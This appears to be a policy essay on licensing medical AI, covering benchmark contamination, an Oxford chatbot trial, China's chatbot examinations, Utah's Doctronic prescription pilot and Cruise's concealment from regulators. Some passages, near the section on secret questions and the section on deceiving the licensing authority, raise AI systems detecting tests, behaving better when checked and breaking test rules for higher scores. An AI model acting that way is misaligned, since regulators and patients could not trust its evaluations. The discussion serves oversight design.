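A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which may include the examination. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen even when developers act in good faith. Models scored significantly lower on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. Scores can also become inflated without contamination, because developers who keep choosing the methods that raise a benchmark score end up with methods fitted to that benchmark.

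Even new questions can differ from the work a system will do. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A good score on them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Medical cases written for human candidates probably have a similar bias. They tend to include the facts that matter and leave out most of the rest, whereas in a real patient's record, a pregnancy may be hard to find among ten years of notes about a knee.

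Human examinations rarely ask the same question in several phrasings, since a doctor who knows that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy will know it however the examiner puts the question. Small changes of wording can alter a language model's answer, so a test with one phrasing per question may not show how the system responds to other phrasings. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from a trial at the University of Oxford in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

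Examinations for humans also leave out abilities that every human candidate has. No medical board checks whether a doctor knows which country the patient is in. In the same trial, a chatbot told a UK participant to call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in one conversation. Such errors are a serious problem for reusing human examinations, whose writers had no reason to test for them.

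Test designers could deal with much of this, but few do so thoroughly. For their review, Bean, Kearns and 27 other experts assessed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere:

- Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 17 per cent used random sampling for at least some of their items. About 12 per cent took all their items from whatever data were readily to hand.
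- About 38 per cent drew on human examinations or other existing sources, and 43 per cent reused data from earlier benchmarks.
- Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These percentages are approximate, because a single reviewer assessed most of the papers, and where two did, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. Even so, a licensing authority that planned to use an existing benchmark as its examination would have few good options.

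### Scores on medical licensing questions

Language models achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing examinations, according to Bean and colleagues' Oxford paper. Nica and colleagues, who are intensive-care doctors, also report increasingly impressive results on specialist examinations. The usual benchmark is MedQA, which is made from licensing-examination questions. A score of about 60 per cent on it corresponds to a human pass.

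An examination that nearly every serious candidate passes can't be used to distinguish between them. Bergman and colleagues would require a clinical AI to match the median human on the USMLE. The leading general-purpose models would probably all do so on the written questions, so the authority would learn little about which of them to trust with prescriptions. The requirement might still exclude a small or badly adapted model.

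A pass also doesn't mean the same thing for software as for a doctor, because the evidence linking scores to later complaints or deaths comes from people who had also spent years on wards. Nica and colleagues argue that a model's pass shows performance on one set of tasks, possibly helped by similar material in its training, and that nobody can extrapolate from it to clinical competence. This seems to describe the evidence correctly, but it leaves open whether a high score is at least a weak predictor of competence, which the Oxford trial tested.

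### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on which of five options, from self-care to an ambulance, was best in each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person should consider in each scenario.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions that led to that choice, until every group had produced 600 responses.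 The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). So the chatbots gave participants no measurable advantage over a web search.

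The middle column of the table shows that the losses occurred in two places. First, participants didn't give the chatbot all the information it needed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts, and in only 7 of those 16 did the participant supply more later. Second, even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Laypeople had to pick the right condition from mostly wrong suggestions, so it would be unfair to blame carelessness.

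To see whether a licensing examination could have predicted this, the researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60 per cent pass standard, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of the participants who used it got the scenario right.

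In the same study, a second language model played the patient as a cheaper substitute for human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as real people. Compared scenario by scenario, their results for courses of action were only weakly related to those of real participants, and their results for conditions showed no relationship. These findings weigh against using simulated patients to automate a licensing authority's interactive tests.

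The trial has limitations. It used models from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Participants read about an illness instead of having one, and all the conditions were common. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people who use them will do any better. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's chatbots. The finding that neither the written questions nor the simulated patients predicted what happened with real users is more likely to hold.

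The problem also affects doctors. Nica and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone did better than either group of doctors. How much this matters depends on the product. A renewal AI that reads the medical record would be less affected than a chatbot that relies on a patient's account, but it would still have to ask about side effects and interpret the reply correctly.

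### China's examination for public chatbots

China already examines generative AI services before they reach the public. Interim rules from July 2023 require a security assessment for services able to shape public opinion, which in practice means most public-facing chatbots and image generators. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, first gave detailed instructions in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and keeps the same number of questions and the same pass marks (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

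The standard lists 31 risks. Seventeen concern discrimination or political and other prohibited content. The rest concern harm to other people's rights, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Random sample | Pass mark |
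|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Human reviewers mark one sample from the large bank, and software marks another using keywords or classifiers. The banks must cover every language and every type of output the service offers.

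Pairing the two refusal tests is good examination design, because a company could pass the first alone by making its model refuse everything, and the second prevents this. Government testers also limit refusals, so models must be able to give "politically correct answers" to sensitive questions, according to CNBC's summary of a Financial Times report. An expert working on a Chinese chatbot told the newspaper that it is difficult to stop a model from ever generating harmful content, so developers add a layer that replaces problematic answers in real time.

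The company mostly examines itself, writing the questions and marking the answers, though it must also submit the question bank to the authorities. Under the 2024 document, it could run the assessment or hire a third party, and at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house report. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft, that essentially nobody hired a third party. The standard is formally only a recommendation, and the version Bit Wise describes did not require testers to try to trick the model into bad answers.

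The government then runs its own tests. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, explains that companies give provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China test accounts before launch. Officials or their contractors question the model, and the company adjusts it until they are satisfied. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies that have had to submit models. Provincial offices often want better results than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

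Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. It works much like licensing, since officials can keep a service offline until they approve of its answers. It is hard to tell whether the examination works, because outsiders cannot compare the models that passed with those that did not. By August 2024, 190 models had passed, but the regulator publishes only successful filings. According to one of the lawyers, a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again.

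The written part is a weak test of competence. The standard requires only 20 questions on each of two risks, inaccurate answers and useless answers. A company that kept to the minimum would have 40 such questions in a bank of 2,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. A medical information service could get all of these wrong, lose about 2 percentage points and still pass comfortably. The standard also requires technical measures to improve accuracy, but the assessor checks only that the company's technical plans include some.

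The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model and then retest it. That is sensible engineering, but if a company uses the same bank for its assessment, it is testing the model on questions already used to optimise it.

### What a 90 per cent pass mark allows

A model can meet a pass mark of 90 per cent and still fail 100 of every 1,000 questions. Its failure rate in ordinary use may be lower, because the questions in the Chinese bank deliberately touch on risks and most users ask about other things. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of such questions and never on anything else. If one query in 1,000 resembles the test questions, a million queries will produce 100 bad answers. If one in ten does, they will produce 10,000. The examination score is the same in both cases, so the regulator needs data on real queries to know which is closer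 to the truth.

The average score also doesn't show which questions the system got wrong. An examination for the renewal AI might contain 900 routine requests, which it should approve, and 100 hazardous ones, such as a pregnant patient asking for a drug that harms the fetus. A program that approves every request without reading it would score 90 per cent and pass. A system that catches all 100 hazards but refers 100 routine requests to a doctor would get the same score.

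The two would behave very differently in a clinic. Let *h* be the share of requests that are hazardous, and let *a* and *b* be a system's failure rates on hazardous and routine requests. Its overall failure rate is *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*. If 20 requests in 1,000 are hazardous, the program that approves everything fails on 2 per cent of requests and the cautious system on nearly 11 per cent. The first program looks much better by overall accuracy, but it sends out 20 dangerous prescriptions. The cautious system sends out none, though it wastes some of the doctors' time.

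Chance also affects the result, though less. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89 per cent will score at least 90 per cent on about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions. A company that can retake the test as often as it likes will eventually pass by chance.

### A cheap floor and how to strengthen it

Examinations are still useful because failing one is strong evidence that a system is unfit for the work, even though passing is only weak evidence that it is fit. A renewal AI that cannot recognise a dangerous drug in a tidy written case is very unlikely to recognise one in an untidy record. Nica and colleagues defend secure knowledge examinations for doctors on similar grounds, as one necessary part of certification. Testing software this way costs very little, and an authority can repeat the test after every update.

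One of the Oxford results supports this defence. When given the scenarios directly, the three models chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time on average. An authority that wanted a system to tell people whether to call an ambulance could have rejected all three on that result, before recruiting any participants. The licensing questions missed the weakness because they covered something else. A cheap examination can therefore be a useful minimum requirement, provided that its questions are drawn from the job the system will do.

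Keeping the questions secret is a defence against contamination, but it is harder with AI systems than with human candidates. A doctor may half-remember a few questions after an examination, whereas a developer that runs the system on its own computers can record every question word for word. The authority would have to run the system on machines it controls, or use each secret set of questions only once. Computer-generated cases would make it affordable to replace the set each time, and rewording some questions would expose systems that depend on a particular phrasing. Secrecy does not help if the system detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

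Interactive cases test more of a clinician's work, because the candidate has to ask for the facts it needs. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system called g-AMIE on a text-based version of the clinical skills examinations that doctors take. Trained actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The system, which was told not to give individual medical advice, took their histories, then drafted a diagnosis and a plan for a supervising physician. Independent physicians, who did not know who had handled each case, rated it above both primary care physicians and nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same restriction.

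The result is impressive, but Google's researchers were examining Google's own system. They acknowledge that the set-up does not replicate clinical practice and probably underestimates the clinicians, who do not normally work that way. Trained actors may also be better at describing symptoms than the Oxford participants were. An authority would benefit from including untrained members of the public in its examination, and this need not be expensive. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, although the doctors' and researchers' time would have added much more.

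When a system advises a professional, the authority could examine the two together. Nica and colleagues suggest giving doctors a case first without AI and then with an AI recommendation that contains a clinically significant error, to see whether they notice the error. They intend this as a test of doctors and stress that nobody has yet validated it, but it could also show whether a system presents its advice in a way that lets doctors catch its mistakes.

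The simplest improvement would be to score dangerous errors separately from harmless ones. The renewal examination could set a much stricter pass mark for hazardous requests than for routine ones, so that the program that approves everything would fail. If a system made no dangerous approvals in 300 randomly chosen hazardous cases, examiners could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of such approvals was below about 1 in 100. Whether that is good enough depends on how many hazardous requests the clinic receives and on whether a pharmacist or doctor would catch the error before the patient took the tablets.

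## What does supervised practice show that an examination cannot?

Supervised practice involves real requests, so it can show how many hazardous ones a clinic receives and how often its pharmacist notices a bad renewal. An examiner cannot learn either from written cases. Supervised practice also exposes the system to problems that test writers tend to leave out, such as a patient who forgets to mention a new drug. But the evidence builds up slowly, from whichever cases arrive, and its quality depends on how well the clinicians do their checking.

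Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a telehealth company, is a useful example because the state has published the contract and some early results.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can work with another state regulator to suspend rules for one company for a limited time. Despite its title, the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final contract, signed in October 2025 for 12 months. In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct or certain telehealth requirements against Doctronic for using AI to renew prescriptions. The division also agrees not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the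 patient. Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue still apply.

Taking part works much like holding a provisional licence, although the office insists that it is neither a licence nor an endorsement. The permission has conditions and a narrow scope, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system checks the photograph against prescription records in the Surescripts network. The patient then answers questions about their condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system recommends it. If the record shows a newer dose, the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, the system must refer the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at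 any point.

The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, from vitamin E to antidepressants and anticoagulants. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

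That last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. In the same memorandum, the office proposes requiring current laboratory results before the system renews the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and blood tests for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs are on the list, as are lisinopril and losartan, common blood-pressure drugs that can harm a fetus. The office acknowledges that a full medical record may show a recent pregnancy that Surescripts would not.

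The office nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their full records or have a free telehealth visit, without making either compulsory. It cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and noted that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has. This argument about access is reasonable, but as the office concedes, a pharmacist or emergency doctor can also see and talk to the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness.

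Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its system approved and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of. A patient with internal bleeding may go to a hospital where no one has heard of Doctronic, so the company's reports could miss some of the most serious cases.

The signed agreement requires adequate financial resources but has no insurance clause. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The state now requires every company in its clinical pilots to insure against AI-related harm or self-insure, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The May memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical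 malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals.

### When the reviews end

Accounts of the pilot differ on how long physicians check every renewal. Becker's reported in January 2026 that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI would handle that class autonomously. Under the signed agreement, physicians instead review the renewals of the first 250 patients in total before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the AI has issued it. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

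The state has since changed the first threshold. Each class of drugs now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that class and the office has approved the move. The count per class is therefore correct under the amended rule, but review does not stop when the pilot reaches it.

The change makes the check much more informative. With 192 drugs, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The published list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances.

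Utah has since approved other pilots, some with stricter terms. The figures for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, come from a comparison that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published. Nolla Health's system can write first prescriptions for acne creams.

| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two independent physicians |
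| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Long-term sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the system to refuse the case or hand it to a person. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company should measure, including how often the system agrees with physicians, but sets no pass mark. Setting one in advance would make it harder for either side to lower the standard after seeing the results.

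### The first five months

The state published five months of results in a data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases, and physicians considered 69 per cent of those escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

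Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the system would have recommended 720 renewals, and a physician would have held back about 65 of them. It would also have escalated about 87 cases that physicians thought it could have renewed. The office described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, which seems right as long as a physician handles the escalated cases promptly.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. A second physician looked at the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. Because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved, this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also give the second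 physician a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. Even 97 per cent would fall short of the standard that Utah set for Legion.

The AI's decision can also match the physicians' judgment and still be wrong, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's pregnancy, the AI and the physician might both approve the renewal, and the case would count as a success.

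After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its system and physicians disagreed. An outside "red team", which deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office has also started an independent evaluation that includes checking the data Doctronic reports, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board. The presentation gives no results from the evaluation.

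### Objections and the pilot's current status

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the state had told them about it only after the fact, and they argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical decision. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That reply addresses the worry about patients only for the first phase. The board, which is only advisory, has since set up a working group that discusses pilots with the office.

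National physician groups object mainly to the later phases. The head of the AMA warned that using AI without physicians' input poses serious risks. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. The agreement figures do not meet this condition because company physicians produced them. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again.

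The office removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list in response to concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. It also removed butalbital, a headache drug.

The FDA has stayed out of the dispute. In January it declined to comment, calling the matter outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The article also reported that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilot depends partly on federal regulators choosing not to intervene, and that could change.

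Doctronic advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop" in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. The later phases would allow that, but in October 2026 a physician still had to approve every recommendation, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo. The original 12 months ended that month, and the office must decide on any extension. Utah also widened the programme in October by announcing the Nolla pilot and two others, one by August AI for prescription renewals and one by Expect Fitness for pelvic-floor physiotherapy, according to Holland & Knight. Outside evaluators will have to vet new applicants.

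### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each case, and that the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* cases without a failure, an authority can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

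| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Doctronic's first two phases, with 1,250 patients, could therefore show, at best, that fewer than about 1 renewal in 400 goes wrong. If the service then handled 100,000 renewals a year, up to 240 could still go wrong. A harm affecting one patient in 10,000 would reach about ten people a year but would probably not appear in the pilot. To rule out a higher rate than that, physicians would have to review 30,000 cases without finding a failure. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate by more than half, to about 4.7/*n*.

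Human residencies have the same weakness, but a new doctor's rare blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, whereas an AI's affects everyone who uses the service.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. If a failure is any renewal that a physician would want to hold back, Doctronic's record is far from clean. If only serious harm counts, the record may be clean because physicians stopped the dangerous renewals, so it would reflect the AI and the physicians together. The record begins to show what the AI does alone only when it issues prescriptions before a physician reviews them, and patients are then already taking the medication.

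An examination is better for testing how a system handles rare hazards. If 2 per cent of requests are hazardous, 1,250 patients making one request each would make only about 25 hazardous ones. Even if the system caught all 25, it could still be missing up to 11 per cent of such cases. An examiner can set 300 hazardous cases in an afternoon. Supervised practice is better at revealing frequent problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a kind of pill label that the system often misreads. An authority should therefore require both and use the mistakes found in practice to write new examination cases.

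Demanding 30,000 reviewed cases before granting any autonomy would delay any benefits of that autonomy. The Utah office cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so a service that keeps more people on their medication might prevent more harm than its rare errors cause. The pilot has not yet shown this. After about three months, the office wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

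### When reviewers stop looking

A physician who has approved 500 sensible renewals in a row will find it hard to read the next one carefully. Busy clinics already have this problem without AI. The office's memorandum describes doctors who work through queues of renewal requests and give each one limited attention. Doctors who trust the software have even less reason to read each request carefully.

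This weakens the check and also distorts the measurement. Suppose the AI makes 40 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000. Attentive reviewers who catch 90 per cent of them will record 36 disagreements, for an agreement rate of 96.4 per cent, which fails Legion's standard. If the reviewers become complacent and catch only 20 per cent, they will record 8 disagreements, and agreement will rise to 99.2 per cent, which passes both stages of the standard. The system hasn't improved, and the number of unsafe recommendations that get past review has risen from 4 to 32.

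An authority could measure reviewers' attention during a pilot by planting errors, a method Nica and colleagues suggest for testing doctors. The authority would mix some unsafe recommendations into the reviewers' queue and intercept any they approved. If the reviewers caught 20 per cent of the planted errors and recorded 8 disagreements with real recommendations, the true number of unsafe real recommendations would be about 40 (8 divided by 0.2). The estimate is good only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

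Another remedy is to have physicians decide cases before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes longer, but doing it for a random sample would be enough. Doctronic's agreement requires neither method. Nolla's use of two independent physicians is an improvement, but a modest one if both are complacent. If each independently caught 20 per cent of errors, together they would catch 36 per cent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both would be reading the same plausible notes.

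A supervisor can also do more than approve a finished recommendation. In the g-AMIE trial by Vedadi and colleagues, the supervising physician reviewed the system's draft and decided what to tell the patient. The final decisions were better than those made when human clinicians took the histories under the same restrictions, and the review took less time than full consultations had in earlier research. This is good evidence that a physician can supervise an AI effectively without repeating all of its work. But the cases were simulated, so the trial cannot show whether physicians would stay alert through months of routine work.

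### Widening the scope in steps

A pilot can help decide how much autonomy to allow a system, not only whether to allow full autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body sets the highest level at which a system may work in a given environment. The level is separate from the system's ability, so a very capable system might still have to wait for approval where mistakes are dangerous.

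In these terms, Doctronic's physicians are approvers in the first phase and would become something close to observers in the third. Utah's amended rule allows the level to differ by group of drugs, so the AI could work alone on some while a physician still approved others. This is more sensible than a single threshold for all 192 drugs, because the AI's performance with eye drops is little evidence of how it would perform with anticoagulants.

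The groups have to be chosen carefully, however. The "Inflammation/Pain" class on Doctronic's list contains both loratadine, an allergy tablet, and prednisone, a steroid. The office wants long-term prednisone patients to see a physician by day 60 and every three months after that. If the state uses that class as a group, 250 uneventful prescriptions could consist almost entirely of allergy tablets and ibuprofen, and prednisone would advance with them. The state would do better to group drugs that cause harm in similar ways and require a minimum number of reviewed cases for each of the riskier ones.

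## Can a system or its developer deceive the licensing authority?

Examinations and supervised practice give an authority good evidence only if the company reports what it finds and the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. But a licence holder may leave out a damaging fact, as the self-driving car company Cruise did in California in 2023. A system may also follow the rules during a test and break them afterwards, or break the test's own rules to get a better score.

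### The Cruise crash

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. To carry paying passengers without a driver, Cruise needed permission from two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before stopping again, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

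Exponent, an engineering consultancy, later found that the car moved this second time because its software had misclassified the collision. The software had stopped tracking the woman accurately just before the impact and wrongly recorded a collision on the car's side. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it looked for a stopping place in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a mistake in its map prevented it from accepting the spot. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

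The events so far show incompetence, and the integrity lapse came the next day, when Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed them ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the longer video on 13 October.

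Cruise's employees remember the meeting differently. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the utilities commission. The firm found that Cruise had told more than 100 employees about the dragging before the meetings with officials that day. Employees planned to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Several believed they had played the whole video to the DMV, although a poor internet connection may have frozen it. Two interviewees had heard that a participant expressed relief afterwards, saying something like "we dodged a bullet".

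Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's approach "fundamentally flawed" but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves less weight than the admissions in the firm's report, because the firm was working for the companies and did not interview the regulators. Cruise's leaders accept that they never told the DMV about the dragging, which makes the argument over the video less important.

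### Two grounds for suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to deploy driverless cars, for two reasons. It said the cars were not safe for the public, since they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was involved in a crash. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to disclose the second movement.

The DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit on the same day. In that order, the department treated the omission as a danger in itself because it made the cars' safety harder to judge (California DMV, 2023). Neither suspension had a set end date, and Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023).

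The two grounds require different remedies. Cruise could correct the collision software, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to do so, Newsday reported. But new software does not make a company more candid, and the DMV would have to rely partly on Cruise's own data to decide whether the software worked. A lapse in integrity therefore also weakens the evidence about competence, which is a good reason to treat the lapse as a separate ground even when nobody was hurt.

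### Fines and the end of the robotaxi business

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, requires a written report within a day of such a crash and an update on the tenth day. Cruise left the dragging out of both, although it had sent the agency the full video on the day of the first report. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report every 90 days on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. It also corrected four other reports after a review of its past filings.

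In November 2024 Cruise also settled a criminal charge. It admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier, although Cruise's admission concerned the written report to NHTSA and not the DMV meeting.

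California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld the full account (Kachwala and Shepardson, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million.

The three fines come to about $2.1 million, but the business consequences were much larger. Cruise's co-founders and nine other leaders resigned or lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 per cent of its workforce, according to CBT News. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). GM cited growing competition and the time and expense of expanding the service. The suspension probably contributed, since it kept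 Cruise's driverless cars out of service in California while competitors carried on, but the closure should not be attributed to concealment alone.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

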